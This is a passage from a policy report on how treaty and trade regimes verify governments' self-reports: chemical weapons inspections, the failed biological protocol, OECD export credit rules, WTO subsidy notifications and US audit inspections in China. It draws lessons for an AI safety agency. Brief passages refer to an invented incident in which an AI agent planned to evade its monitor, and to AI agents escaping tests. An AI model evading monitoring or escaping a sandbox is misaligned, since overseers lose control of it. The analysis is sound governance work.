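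Inspectors need to enter ordinary factories because some chemicals with everyday uses can also be made into weapons. Thiodiglycol, for example, is a solvent in ballpoint ink, and a chemist can turn it into mustard gas in one step.

A member that suspects another of making a dishonest declaration can request a "challenge inspection" of any site in that country, declared or not. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council, the member governments that supervise the OPCW, vote within 12 hours to stop it. Jonathan Tucker, who had also worked on the 1993 study, reports in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2001) that no government requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first four years. He suggests that Washington may have held back for fear of exposing its intelligence sources or provoking an inspection in return.

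Routine reporting depends on national law, because the convention binds governments and only a government can require a company to report. The OPCW (2025) found that 166 of its 193 members had reported passing such laws. Some governments' accounts of their legislation did not match their earlier accounts, which the agency attributed partly to poor record-keeping. An international agency will probably see many such inconsistencies, and they can look much like concealment.

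### Three years without American declarations

The United States declared its military chemical sites and opened them to inspection. Its industry declarations were due in 1997, but the OPCW did not receive them until early May 2000. The country had about a third of the world's chemical production capacity, so a large part of the global industry stayed closed to inspectors for three years.

Domestic politics seems to have been the main cause of the delay. *Still Rudderless*, a 1999 essay by Smithson that relies partly on anonymous interviews, describes a year and a half of neglect and political manoeuvring before Congress passed the necessary law in October 1998. Government departments then argued over who would be in charge until President Clinton settled the matter in June 1999. The Commerce Department issued its rules on 30 December. There is little sign that anyone stalled to hide what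 companies were doing, but the delay still left the OPCW without the information.

The OPCW moved some of the inspections it had planned in the United States for 1999 to other countries with large chemical industries, which angered those countries. According to Smithson, Italy, China, France and Germany threatened in the Executive Council to stop inspections on their territory. Tucker writes that the European states did refuse further inspections that year until the United States complied. Iran, which was also late, could cite the American example, and Washington could not credibly object.

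The European refusal put pressure on Washington, although Washington was already preparing its rules and might well have issued them just as soon without it. But the refusal also reduced inspections in countries that had declared their plants.

### What the 1998 law withheld from inspectors

The US *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* required American companies to report. Much of the act protects their confidential business information without keeping anything from the OPCW. An official who leaks such information faces up to five years in prison, and competitors cannot get it through a freedom-of-information request. A company can sue the US government if an inspector steals a secret. An FBI agent must accompany every inspection team, but staff from the environmental and workplace-safety agencies may not, presumably so that companies need not worry that an arms inspection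 will lead to a pollution case. The act also orders officials to give the OPCW the information that the convention requires.

Three other provisions do reduce what the OPCW can learn. The best known lets the president refuse an inspection that "may pose a threat" to national security. The convention contains no such right, as the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* points out, and in 1984 the United States itself proposed inspections at any time and place with no right of refusal. Some Clinton administration officials called the clause boilerplate protecting the country from frivolous requests, while others said no president would ever use it. Smithson answers that the convention already has rules against frivolous requests, and that even an unused clause encourages other governments to copy it. Her second point seems stronger. The clause also covers "any facility",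 so on its face a president could use it to keep inspectors out of a commercial plant on a routine visit.

The law also forbids inspectors to send samples to a laboratory outside the United States, a condition the Senate set when it approved the convention in 1997. This probably does not affect most inspections, because inspectors bring their own equipment and would seldom need an outside laboratory. But Issues in Science and Technology's *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* argues that detailed analysis at a certified laboratory may be crucial in the rare case where it is unclear whether a country has cheated. A suspicious government would not trust an American laboratory to clear an American sample, just as Washington would not accept Iran's tests of Iranian samples.

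The third provision exempts diluted chemicals. A company need not report a mixture, or accept a routine inspection because of it, if the mixture contains less than 10% of a Schedule 2 chemical or less than 80% of a Schedule 3 chemical. According to Smithson, American officials and industry representatives had informally agreed with other governments on a 30% threshold for Schedule 3 chemicals. For example, a plant might make 1,000 tonnes a year of a 70% solution of triethanolamine, a Schedule 3 chemical. The solution would contain 700 tonnes of triethanolamine, more than twenty times the amount that normally triggers a report. The plant would have to report the solution under the 30% rule, but not under the American law.

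This exemption is the clearest case of filtering in the law. The company never reports the exempt information to the government, so nobody has to strike it from a declaration. An AI agency could have the same trouble if home states decided for themselves what counts as a reportable incident or a powerful model.

Tucker reports that India and Russia took steps to copy the American exemptions, and Smithson reports that two countries told the head of the OPCW they would adopt the ban on exporting samples. Germany, France and Japan had also weakened inspection on their own initiative by pushing for a rule that lets host officials photocopy inspectors' notebooks. The Executive Council kept the rule against the advice of the OPCW's own lawyers. An inspector who knows that the host will read the notebook may hesitate to record a suspicion, especially since any government can bar an inspector without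 giving a reason.

### Why chemical companies accepted inspection

Smithson says the chemical industry had worked for years to make the inspections acceptable and did not lobby for the American exemptions. A separate exemption for by-products in waste did benefit some companies, and was meant to help paper manufacturers in particular. But the main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, supported the convention throughout.

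Chemical companies had not always supported arms control. During the First World War, part of the American industry made chemical weapons, and the industry later lobbied successfully against ratifying the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned their use. The public outcry over napalm and Agent Orange in Vietnam persuaded manufacturers that military work could badly damage their reputation. The association began to support a ban in 1978. By then, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, its members no longer had a financial stake in chemical weapons, and they thought it better to help write the rules than to have them imposed.

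In 1989 a conference in Canberra brought diplomats together with representatives of about 95% of the world's chemical production capacity. An industry group then met regularly in Geneva to advise the negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its advice led to several provisions that limit how intrusive an inspection can be and protect trade secrets. Companies receive advance notice, visits have a time limit, and a government can negotiate an agreement with the OPCW on what inspectors may see at a particular plant. Companies may also cover sensitive equipment, as the Brazilian operator did with its centrifuges.

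In June 1991 the industry even asked for wider inspection. The draft concentrated on plants that made listed chemicals, which were mostly in Western countries. The American association and its foreign counterparts proposed random inspections of every plant capable of making weapons agents or their ingredients. This would have made it harder to hide weapons work in an ordinary factory and spread the burden more evenly among competitors. The US government favoured the idea at first, but narrowed the definition after becoming concerned about secret military sites that handled controlled chemicals. Some developing countries also wanted it narrower. The final text extended inspection considerably, but less than the companies had proposed.

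Companies also had a commercial reason to want the United States in the convention, which restricts trade in listed chemicals with countries outside it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Business backs the CWC* quotes a letter to the Senate in which the association's president, Fred Webber, said the industry could lose "hundreds of millions in overseas sales" if the United States stayed out. Webber was lobbying, so the figure deserves some caution, but the motive is easy to believe.

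Companies still worried about their secrets, mainly about industrial espionage, and an inspection team could include nationals of competitor countries. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that companies could manage the risk with preparation, and that inspections might add only slightly to the espionage they already faced. According to the Congressional Research Service, by November 2003 the United States had prosecuted nobody for unlawfully disclosing information under the convention. That is mildly reassuring, but inspections of American industry had started only three years earlier, and a company may never learn that it has lost a secret.

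American officials were sometimes more protective than the companies. When inspections finally began, Tucker writes, officials drew the boundary of a plant so narrowly that inspectors could not confirm the absence of banned chemicals. The companies were generally willing to compromise, but the officials refused. The OPCW responded by inspecting the same sites repeatedly, so the companies bore the burden of their government's refusal. An agency should therefore be careful about accepting a government's claim that its industry wants secrecy.

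### The biological protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but gives nobody the job of checking that members comply. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol, an additional binding agreement, to fill that gap. By 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth, had turned a 343-page draft full of disputed passages into a 218-page compromise. Under it, governments would have had to declare certain biological facilities, and staff of a new international organisation would have made regular "transparency visits" to some of them.

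On 23 and 24 July 2001, speakers for more than 50 of the roughly 55 countries in the talks supported this text as the basis for an agreement, according to Pearson, Dando and Sims in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol*. The next day the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected it and said no amount of redrafting would make it acceptable. The talks collapsed, according to Whitehair and Brugger in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*.

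*Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (Mahley, 2001) begins the American argument with the difficulty of detecting cheating. For economic reasons, only a limited number of recognisable plants make the ingredients of chemical weapons, so governments can declare them all, and an undeclared plant is suspicious in itself. But almost any sizeable biological facility could be used for weapons work. The United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands, and they kept changing. The protocol would have covered a small and rather arbitrary selection of these sites, and inspectors would have visited only some of those selected.

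If a country has 10,000 relevant sites, declares 200 and receives five visits a year, a site chosen at random has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a visit in a given year. A government that wanted to cheat could avoid routine visits entirely by choosing an undeclared site. Mahley added that most visits would take place in the countries least likely to be cheating.

He also argued that the protocol would endanger American biodefence, the research that prepares a country for a biological attack. The United States had described a larger programme than any other participant and therefore had more to lose. Full declarations might reveal weaknesses in its defences to an enemy, but broad exemptions would let a country that was violating the treaty conceal its work.

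His last main objection concerned confidential business information. A visitor to a drug factory could learn its production capacity, which indicates market size and likely profit, or notice an arrangement of equipment that makes production cheaper. A company could cover sensitive items or refuse access to some rooms, but it could never be sure what an inspector had inferred from the rest. Using these protections might also make an innocent company look guilty, and a competitor could exploit the suspicion. The company might lose business before it could clear its name.

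American drug companies had similar worries. Their trade association, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), feared the loss of secrets, unjustified damage to companies' reputations and expensive new regulation. It wanted any monitoring to follow due process and presume innocence, and it asked for a cost-benefit study of every part of the protocol. It was open to a protocol it considered well designed. PhRMA had also supported ratifying the chemical convention, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*, so its members did not object to international inspection in principle.

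Supporters of the protocol thought that imperfect checks were better than none. James Leonard, a former ambassador, told a congressional hearing that July that completing the protocol would improve American security despite its clear flaws, according to the summary published with Mahley's testimony, *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001). Mandatory declarations can also help expose cheating without routine visits. Other governments can compare a false declaration with their own intelligence, and a country that has a duty to declare its sites will find it harder to explain an undeclared one once somebody finds it.

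The business argument depends heavily on the argument about detection. If visits can't reveal cheating, even a small risk to companies is too much. But if visits would deter some cheating, somebody has to estimate how much companies would lose, and Mahley gave no example of a secret lost in a chemical inspection. Chemical companies already declared their annual production, which also gives competitors a clue to capacity. In biology, inspectors may be able to steal a process and still miss a weapons programme, because equipment reveals how much a factory can produce, but the same fermenter can grow a vaccine strain or a weapon.

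Rejecting the protocol prevented the creation of an agency that could have requested the information. This had a more lasting effect than shielding in the strict sense, which means withholding information from an agency that already has a right to it. The protocol might have failed anyway, because some delegations wanted to end separate controls on biological exports, and one wanted to delete all protection for proprietary information, arguing that only a few advanced countries cared about it.

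### Why the outcomes differed

Protecting confidential business information was probably only part of the reason the United States rejected inspections for biological weapons. It had accepted a similar risk for its chemical industry, which was larger and equally worried about espionage. But the United States had already given up chemical weapons permanently and was legally bound to destroy its stockpile, so it had fewer military secrets to protect there. It had a large biological defence programme to protect, and much less hope of catching violators through biological inspections. The chemical industry had also spent more than a decade shaping the rules and stood to lose sales if the United States stayed out of the chemical weapons treaty.

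Frontier AI resembles chemistry in that the companies training the strongest models, and their largest data centres, are few and easy to identify, so a reasonably complete list is possible. Once training ends, it is closer to biology, because anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on ordinary servers elsewhere. An agreement to report on training and testing therefore looks more feasible than one that requires finding every place where a dangerous model might be running.

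The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors, so governments rely mainly on reports that they write about themselves. In 1986 the convention's members agreed to exchange annual reports on subjects such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. No agency checks these reports, and until the 2020s fewer than half of the members submitted one each year. In December 2022 members set up a working group on strengthening the convention, with verification on its agenda. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system.

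## OECD export credits: governments reporting on support for their own exporters

Governments also report on themselves when they finance their own exporters. These reports go to commercial rivals, who could lose a contract because of a false report, so they have a much stronger reason to check than most readers of the annual reports on biological research.

An export credit lets a foreign buyer pay for a large purchase, such as a power station or a fleet of trams, over several years. The credit is "official" when the exporter's government lends the money, or guarantees or insures a bank's loan. Most rich countries have an export credit agency for this purpose, such as the Export-Import Bank (EXIM) in the United States. The agency sets or approves the terms, so a government that misreports them can't blame a company for misleading it.

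### Why a government would hide a cheap loan

A government that lends below the market rate gives the foreign buyer a discount, which makes its own exporter more likely to win the sale. Rival governments that learn of the discount can match it, and the exporter then loses its advantage. A subsidised loan is therefore most useful when the buyer knows the terms and other governments do not. Secrecy also keeps the next customer from demanding the same rate.

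If many governments do this, buyers collect subsidies from all of them and exporters end up in roughly the same competitive position as before. *Will OECD governments avoid the path towards a new credit war*, a paper on the Danish export credit agency's website, describes the 1970s as the last time this got badly out of control. A small group of OECD countries agreed on an informal "Consensus" in 1976 and built on it two years later with the Arrangement, according to the OECD's *Arrangement and sector understandings*.

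### What the Arrangement requires

The current text is the OECD's *Arrangement on Officially Supported Export Credits* (2026). It has eleven participants: Australia, Canada, the European Union, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Switzerland, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States. It is a "Gentlemen's Agreement", which any participant can leave with 180 days' notice. A secretariat at the OECD monitors how it works, but has no inspectors.

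The Arrangement covers credit that the buyer repays over two years or more, except for military equipment and farm products. The buyer must pay at least 15% of the price up front. Two further rules limit how cheap the rest can be:

- **Minimum interest.** A government that lends at a fixed rate must charge at least a reference rate, which follows government bond yields plus a margin.
- **Minimum premium.** The government must also charge a fee for the risk that the buyer will not repay. The minimum depends on the buyer's country and creditworthiness and on the length of the loan. Without this rule, a government could charge the proper interest rate and give the discount through the fee.

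Four procedures help participants to find out whether the others are keeping to these limits.

1. **Notice.** A government must tell the others about certain exceptional deals at least ten days before it commits itself. These are deals worth more than 10 million special drawing rights, an International Monetary Fund unit (roughly $14 million in all), with a feature such as repayment over more than ten years. For some deals with a reduced premium, any other participant can ask for a discussion, which adds ten more days.
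2. **Questions.** An agency that has received an application for support can ask another what it would offer. The asker must state the best terms it would itself support, so it cannot fish for information without giving some away. The other agency has seven days to reply, in confidence, and must correct its answer without delay if the answer stops being true.
3. **Challenge.** A participant with reasonable grounds to think an offer is too generous can tell the secretariat, which informs everyone immediately. The government behind the offer has two working days to explain it. Any participant can then ask for a meeting within five working days, and the disputed terms cannot take effect until the meeting has reached an outcome.
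4. **Matching.** A participant may offer the same terms as a rival, including a rival outside the Arrangement, even if those terms would otherwise break the rules. It must first make every reasonable effort to verify that a government really is behind the rival offer, and it must tell the other participants what it plans to do.

Governments only have to report ordinary deals afterwards. A government that means to break the rules is unlikely to give notice, so the other participants usually need some other hint before they can ask a useful question.

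### A hidden discount in numbers

Suppose a city wants new trams. Birch, a manufacturer in one participating country, asks $100 million. Alder, a manufacturer in another, asks $105 million for equally good trams. The city will pay 15% upfront, borrow the rest from the winner's government, and repay it in ten equal yearly instalments plus interest. The minimum interest rate is 5%. For simplicity, assume that the city also discounts future payments at 5% and that both governments charge the same premium.

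Now Alder's government secretly offers 3%. The loan is $89.25 million, so the city saves about $1.8 million in interest in the first year and less each year as it pays the loan down. In today's money the total saving is 0.02 × Σ Bₜ/1.05ᵗ, where Bₜ is the balance outstanding during year t. This comes to about 9.1% of the loan, or $8.1 million, which is more than the difference in price.

| | Alder's price after the saving | Birch's price after the saving | Winner | Cost of the subsidy |
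|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both governments charge 5% | $105.0 million | $100.0 million | Birch | None |
| Alder's government charges 3% | $96.9 million | $100.0 million | Alder | $8.1 million to Alder's country |
| Birch's government matches the 3% | $96.9 million | $92.3 million | Birch | $7.7 million to Birch's country |

Matching gives the contract back to the cheaper manufacturer, but Birch's taxpayers have now given the city $7.7 million for trams it would have bought from Birch anyway. So matching works best as a threat, because Alder's government has no reason to offer 3% if it expects Birch to match.

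The threat works only if Birch's government learns of the 3% before the city signs, which is why the Arrangement sets deadlines in days. An AI agency would usually have a little longer, because a late warning about a flaw can still protect people it has not yet harmed.

Birch's government will probably hear about the 3% loan from the city, which wants a better offer from Birch. But the city has just as much reason to invent a 3% loan, which is why the duty to verify matters.

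### Why exchanging information worked

*Disciplining trade finance* (Moravcsik, 1989) attributes the Arrangement's success to how governments organise their institutions, the relative power of states, and the practical value of information.

An official at Birch's export credit agency hears about Alder's offer only from Birch and the city, and both gain by exaggerating it. Without a way to check, the official must either subsidise the trams to compete with an offer that may not exist or risk losing the order. A call to Alder's agency can settle the matter. That agency could lie, but it will need honest answers itself in some other competition next month, and a lie may be exposed when the contract becomes public.

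The exchange therefore saves money for the governments that supply the information. This is an advantage over nuclear and chemical declarations, where a government that reports fully is inspected and gets little in return.

Moravcsik's other two factors make the lesson harder to apply elsewhere. The first is that a government's threat to match subsidies is credible only if it can afford to. The second is institutional, in that a finance ministry that pays for the subsidies has more reason to want limits than a trade ministry that takes credit for the exports. AI incident reporting may have no obvious counterpart to the finance ministry, because no part of the government saves money by reporting an incident.

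There is respectable evidence that the Arrangement reduced subsidies, though much of it comes from interested parties. The European Commission (1998), which represents the EU in the talks, found that the Arrangement was clearly pushing subsidies down. The OECD's *The Export Credit Arrangement*, a collection of essays by negotiators and others, credits it with saving taxpayers billions of dollars.

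### Lending outside the rules

A government can also help an exporter with a kind of finance that the Arrangement does not cover. EXIM estimates the size of each kind in its *Report to the U.S. Congress on Global Export Credit Competition*. The latest edition, which covers 2025, puts official medium- and long-term support worldwide at $197.2 billion, down from $227.9 billion in 2016.

| Type of support | 2025 | Share in 2025 | Share in 2016 |
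|---|---|---|---|
| Export credit under the Arrangement | $98.5 billion | 50% | 29% |
| Export credit outside the Arrangement | $24.1 billion | 12% | 22% |
| Investment support: finance for companies' foreign subsidiaries and partners | $52.5 billion | 27% | 40% |
| Untied support: loans with no formal duty to buy from the lender's country | $17.0 billion | 9% | 9% |
| Market windows: official loans on commercial terms | $5.0 billion | 3% | Under 1% |

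The OECD's own totals would not reveal the other half. The OECD's *Export credits* page counts only credit that participants gave under the Arrangement.

**Market windows** are the simplest way to avoid the Arrangement's limits, which do not apply when an official agency lends at what it considers the market rate. Alder's government could describe its 3% loan this way, and a rival would have to prove that no private bank would have lent at that rate. In practice, the sums are small. EXIM names Belgium's agency as the main provider today and sees little competitive pressure from it.

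Untied loans are a bigger concern. EXIM describes a move towards "semi-tied" loans, where the buyer is not strictly required to buy from the lender's country but the agency makes clear that it expects some benefit at home. The borrower usually reports its purchases on a "best effort" basis, without detailed certificates, so outsiders, and possibly the agency too, have no reliable record of what the loan paid for. Members of the Arrangement started much of this shift themselves, and the Council of the European Union's *Report on developments in the EU's export finance system* (2026) warns that their growing use of untied finance threatens fair competition.

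**Tied aid** is a grant or cheap loan that a poorer country must spend in the donor's country, so a government can present a sales subsidy as generosity. The Arrangement restricts it to poorer countries and requires a minimum gift element. Alder's loan, at about 9% gift, would not qualify. A donor must normally give notice at least 30 working days before bidding closes, which leaves rivals time to respond. If at least 80% of the aid is a gift, the donor need only report it within two working days after committing. This exception is sensible because such a large gift makes aid an expensive way to win a sale.

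A donor may go ahead with an offer that the other participants do not support, but it must then write to the OECD's Secretary-General to explain what national interest, unrelated to trade, forces it to do so. The participants expect such letters to be rare. An AI agency could ask a home state for a similar letter whenever the state withholds a relevant fact, since a minister may hesitate to sign a letter that could later look foolish.

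**Chinese credit** is outside the Arrangement because China is not a participant. EXIM estimates that China's two agencies, China Eximbank and Sinosure, provided about $23.5 billion of export credit in 2025. That is 19% of the world total and nearly all the export credit outside the Arrangement. The two agencies' activity fell after peaking at about $39 billion in 2018, dropped further during the pandemic and has only partly recovered.

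Some of the lending has probably moved to less visible sources. EXIM built a limited dataset of deals by Chinese state-owned companies in advanced industries, including AI and semiconductors. The yearly number of deals more than doubled between 2018 and 2019, as the agencies were lending less, and has since averaged about 50. The companies financed these deals with their own money or loans from state banks. The Arrangement's larger share of the visible total may therefore exaggerate its recovery. The blog post *Can the WTO Discipline China's Export Credits?* quotes the trade scholar Kristen Hopewell on the Arrangement's weakening authority.

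Most of the nearly thirty agencies in EXIM's report answered its request for data, but neither Chinese agency did, so EXIM reconstructed the Chinese figures by compiling a database from research and industry publications. China Eximbank also puts confidentiality clauses in its loans to foreign governments. These make it harder for rival lenders to learn its terms from borrowers, their best source, because a borrower that has promised secrecy can't easily use one lender's terms to bargain with another. A government that doesn't know the terms of a Chinese offer can make little use of its right to match them.

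An attempt to write rules that included China failed partly over disclosure. Barack Obama and Xi Jinping, then China's vice-president, started the talks in 2012. The EU and ten other governments suspended the technical negotiations in November 2020, citing, among other things, the lack of agreement on revealing the terms of loans. The Arrangement's members also disagree about disclosure. In November 2025, only five of the eleven members (Australia, the EU, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom) signed a statement on voluntarily disclosing the energy deals they notify under the Arrangement, according to the Council of the European Union.

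### Brussels reviews its members' reports

The Arrangement is a gentlemen's agreement, but Regulation 1233/2011 makes it law throughout the EU. The regulation also requires each member state to report yearly on its export credit agencies to the European Commission. The Commission must then evaluate, in a review for the European Parliament, whether the agencies comply with the EU's objectives and obligations, including those on human rights and the environment.

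Unlike Euratom's inspectors, the Commission's officials here only read what the governments send.

ECA Watch, a coalition of campaign groups, complained in 2015 that the Commission was not checking the agencies properly. The Commission replied that it was not responsible for what the member states put in their reports. ECA Watch took its complaint to the European Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, whose office investigates bad administration in EU institutions.

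In May 2018 the European Ombudsman (2018) found that the Commission had committed maladministration. The Ombudsman had examined the Commission's reviews for 2011 to 2014 and called them very "light". The reviews hardly changed from year to year, and in them the Commission concluded that the export credit agencies had complied but did not explain how it knew.

The Commission's defence was mainly legal. It argued that the regulation required it to base its review on the governments' information, but not to verify that information. It said it would have a reason to investigate only if it had factual evidence of a breach. O'Reilly asked how such evidence could emerge if the governments' reports were uninformative.

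The Commission made a fair point about its powers, since the regulation sets no common standard for the reports and lets each government decide their form. But the regulation doesn't prevent the Commission from asking better questions, and a government that refused to answer would at least be doing so openly. ECA Watch made a similar argument.

A working group of officials from the member states had drawn up the checklist that governments could use for their reports. When the Commission raised the Parliament's criticisms with the group in late 2013, several governments refused to consider any change. The governments under review therefore had a say in what the reviewer learned, even without hiding any loans. The inquiry examined the quality of the reviews and did not establish that any government had concealed anything.

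The European Ombudsman's *Decision in case 212/2016/JN* closed the case in December 2018. The Commission still disagreed about the law but promised to propose a better checklist. ECA Watch welcomed this but rightly objected that the improvement would depend on the member states. According to the Council, governments agreed on a revised template nearly five years later, in September 2023, meant to add a sector-by-sector review of the climate effects of their lending. An AI agency should write its own questionnaire before its members get used to a weak one.

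### Missing subsidy reports at the WTO

The World Trade Organization (WTO) asks governments for more information than the OECD does but receives less. Its members must regularly report their subsidies, not just export credits, so that other members can judge whether those subsidies distort trade.

WTO members' subsidy reports for 2025 were due on 30 June of that year. Sixteen months later, 73 of the 166 members had filed, according to the WTO's *Transparency remains core priority in work of subsidies committee* (2026). The share that reported, including those that said they had no subsidies, fell from 77% for 1995 to 44% for 2025.

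Some governments fail to report because they lack the staff or can't get their own ministries to cooperate, not because they are hiding something. Yet the WTO invited 33 members to a round of practical help in November 2026, and only nine had said they would come. Outsiders can't tell from a missing report whether a government is hiding something, short of staff or not bothered, and there is little penalty in any of these cases. The OECD's participants are fewer and richer, and they use one another's answers in ongoing competitions, which probably explains much of the difference.

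WTO rules offer a partial remedy. If a member has not reported a subsidy, another member can raise it with that government. If that government still does not report it, the other member can formally report the subsidy to the subsidies committee, which is called a counter-notification.

In October 2011 the United States filed lists of nearly 200 Chinese subsidy programmes and 50 Indian ones with the WTO. *United States Details China and India Subsidy Programs in Submission to WTO* (Office of the US Trade Representative, 2011) explains why. China had joined the WTO in 2001 and reported its subsidies once, in 2006. India had just filed its first report in almost ten years, which listed three programmes.

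The American list is in the WTO's *Request from the United States to China* (2011), and most of its entries are official documents with titles, dates and reference numbers. One entry, which includes a web address, is an opinion by the party committee and government of Wuyi County on helping small businesses. American officials had found the programmes through earlier WTO disputes, investigations into whether to impose duties on subsidised imports, and a green-technology investigation that began with a petition from the United Steelworkers union. More than 100 of the measures came from provincial and local governments, and 83 of those carried out a single national initiative to promote "famous export brands".

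A government can hardly keep such a programme secret, because companies have to know about it to apply. But China had not collected the programmes in one report that other governments could use.

The United States left out numerous subsidies that only particular Chinese companies received, because its information about them included confidential business information from the duty investigations, which it had promised to keep secret. A government that learned of a foreign developer's safety failure through confidential testing could be unable to report it for the same reason.

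Counter-notification put the programmes on the record but was much less successful at getting China to report them. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2016) was still pressing China about hundreds of unreported subsidies from earlier lists. By then the United States had filed a third list, and it filed a fourth, on fisheries, in 2016. Legal action did more to end the subsidies. China dropped a wind-power fund in 2011 after the United States began a WTO dispute, and in April 2016 it agreed to dismantle another export programme that the United States had challenged (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2017). China did file a subsidy report for 2025, which the committee was reviewing in October 2026, but the report may be incomplete.

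### What rivals could detect in AI safety

A rival can often detect a hidden export subsidy because someone outside the government knows about it and has a reason to talk. The buyer wants a better offer, and the losing manufacturer wants to know why it lost. An AI safety failure inside a company may have no outside witness. In the invented incident at the start, the hospital supplier knew that someone had entered its systems, but not about the attempt eleven days earlier or the agent's plan to evade the monitor. If the monitor had stopped the agent inside the sandbox, nobody outside the company would have known about the incident.

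Rival governments can still test any model the developer sells to the public and examine attacks on their own networks. Failures in unreleased models, internal test results, and warnings that managers ignored are much harder to find. This information is probably more valuable to an agency that wants to prevent accidents.

Breaches are also easier to recognise in trade finance than in AI. If the minimum interest rate is 5%, officials can establish within two working days that a 3% loan is too cheap. There is no comparable number for how secure a sandbox must be. Developers who report under the OECD's voluntary AI framework describe their practices, which gives a rival little to compare with a limit. An AI agency could not adopt anything as quick as the Arrangement's challenge procedure without the common definition of an incident that Bengio asked for.

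Matching would be harmful if governments used it for AI. When Birch's government matches a cheap loan, it cancels Alder's advantage and wastes some public money. If a government responded to a rival's careless testing by letting its own developers test carelessly, it would also cancel the commercial advantage, but it would increase the danger, including to countries that develop no AI. Governments would need to threaten a different response, one that would outweigh whatever the concealing state gained.

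The Arrangement's rules for asking questions would transfer better. Developers in different countries face some of the same failures, so their governments could gain from comparing those failures, as export credit agencies gain from comparing offers. Under the Arrangement's rule, a government that wanted to know whether a rival country's AI agents had escaped from tests would first have to describe what had happened in its own companies' laboratories. It would then get an answer within seven days, and a correction if the facts changed. Defence ministries would object to some of these exchanges, but they would have less reason to object when both countries had already seen the failure.

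## China: company audit papers and software flaws kept from foreign bodies

For twenty years China kept American inspectors from the files of Chinese companies' auditors. It let the inspectors in only after the US Congress threatened to ban those companies from American stock exchanges. China also controls who hears about newly discovered software flaws, and foreign pressure has done little to change that.

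The audit inspectors work for an American regulator, and the outsiders who most urgently need to hear about a software flaw are usually the people who maintain the software. Neither group belongs to a treaty agency, and China had never promised by treaty to give either one the information. South Korea, by contrast, had promised the IAEA an account of its nuclear material.

### What the audit inspectors wanted

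A company that sells shares in New York must publish accounts, and an independent auditor must check them. The auditor keeps working papers, which record the evidence it examined and how it reached its opinion. An inspector can read these papers to tell whether the auditor checked the accounts before signing off.

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to carry out such inspections, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The law also covers foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its drafters thought exempting them would leave "a significant loophole", according to a PCAOB board member's speech, *Financial Statement Auditors*. The PCAOB now inspects firms in more than 50 jurisdictions.

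Most countries reached agreements with the PCAOB, but China did not. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022), the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), which regulates the country's stock markets, limited foreign regulators' access to audit documents in 2009 on grounds of national security. The two sides signed a memorandum in 2013 and began a pilot inspection in 2016, but the PCAOB soon judged the access insufficient and the pilot stalled.

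China's refusal to allow audit inspections had very little effect on its companies, which kept raising money in New York. By 2022, about 200 of them, together worth some $1.3 trillion, traded on American exchanges without meeting American inspection requirements.

### The trading ban

The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020 changed that. It works in three steps:

1. The PCAOB determines whether a foreign authority's position prevents it from inspecting audit firms completely.
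2. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, identifies the listed companies that use those firms.
3. If this happens three years in a row, the SEC bans trading in the companies' shares.

The first year that counted was 2021, so the earliest bans would have come in 2024. Congress later shortened the three years to two. The act also makes the companies disclose government ownership and any Communist Party officials on their boards.

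The act sets a market-access condition, which means a company may sell, list or buy in a market only if outside inspectors can check it. This punishes companies for their government's decision, which looks unfair to a company that would happily open its books, but it gives them a strong reason to lobby that government for access. Inspectors also don't have to show that anything is wrong. The PCAOB only has to report that it could not get access, whereas an IAEA special inspection amounts to an accusation.

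In 2021 the PCAOB determined that China was obstructing its inspections. On 26 August 2022 it signed an agreement with the CSRC and China's finance ministry. The Congressional Research Service thinks the act "likely prompted" the Chinese government to settle. That seems right, since nearly two decades of talks had failed before the act set a deadline, and the two sides reached a deal less than two years after it did.

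### Two accounts of one agreement

The governments did not publish the text, reportedly at China's request. Each issued its own description, and the two descriptions differed on who would control the process. The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (December 2022) reports what happened when inspectors tested the process.

| | American description | Chinese description | What the PCAOB reported afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
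| Choice of audits | The PCAOB decides alone | The two sides communicate thoroughly when planning | It chose without Chinese input and named its choices only after signing |
| Papers | Inspectors can transfer what they need to the PCAOB | Chinese authorities obtain and transfer everything | The authorities supplied everything on time |
| Sensitive data | No redactions, but inspectors may only view some items | The two sides must agree how to use and protect it | The authorities withheld and redacted nothing |
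| Interviews | Direct access to all staff on the audit | Chinese officials take part | The authorities arranged every interview it asked for |

The two descriptions conflict less than they seem to. Chinese officials remained intermediaries between the inspectors and the audit firms, which let Beijing say that no foreigner had bypassed the state, but they gave up the power to decide what the inspectors would see. An AI agency might get further by bargaining for the power to decide what its inspectors see than by trying to remove the home government from the process.

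The view-only rule is a form of managed access with generous terms for the inspectors. According to the law firm Winston & Strawn (2022), the PCAOB may keep even restricted data if an inspection requires it, and may pass the data to the SEC for use in enforcement.

The agreement is weaker at an earlier stage, because it covers the auditor's files but the company decides what to give the auditor. Davis Polk's *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight* expected companies to help decide whether information for their auditors contained state secrets. If a company withholds a document on those grounds, inspectors can read the auditor's complete, unredacted file without finding it. They might notice that the auditor accepted limited evidence, but they would not learn what was missing.

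### What the first inspections found

More than 30 PCAOB staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong between September and November 2022 inspecting two firms, KPMG Huazhen from the mainland and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) in Hong Kong. Yiu reported in the South China Morning Post that Beijing had never before let audit records leave the mainland for inspection.

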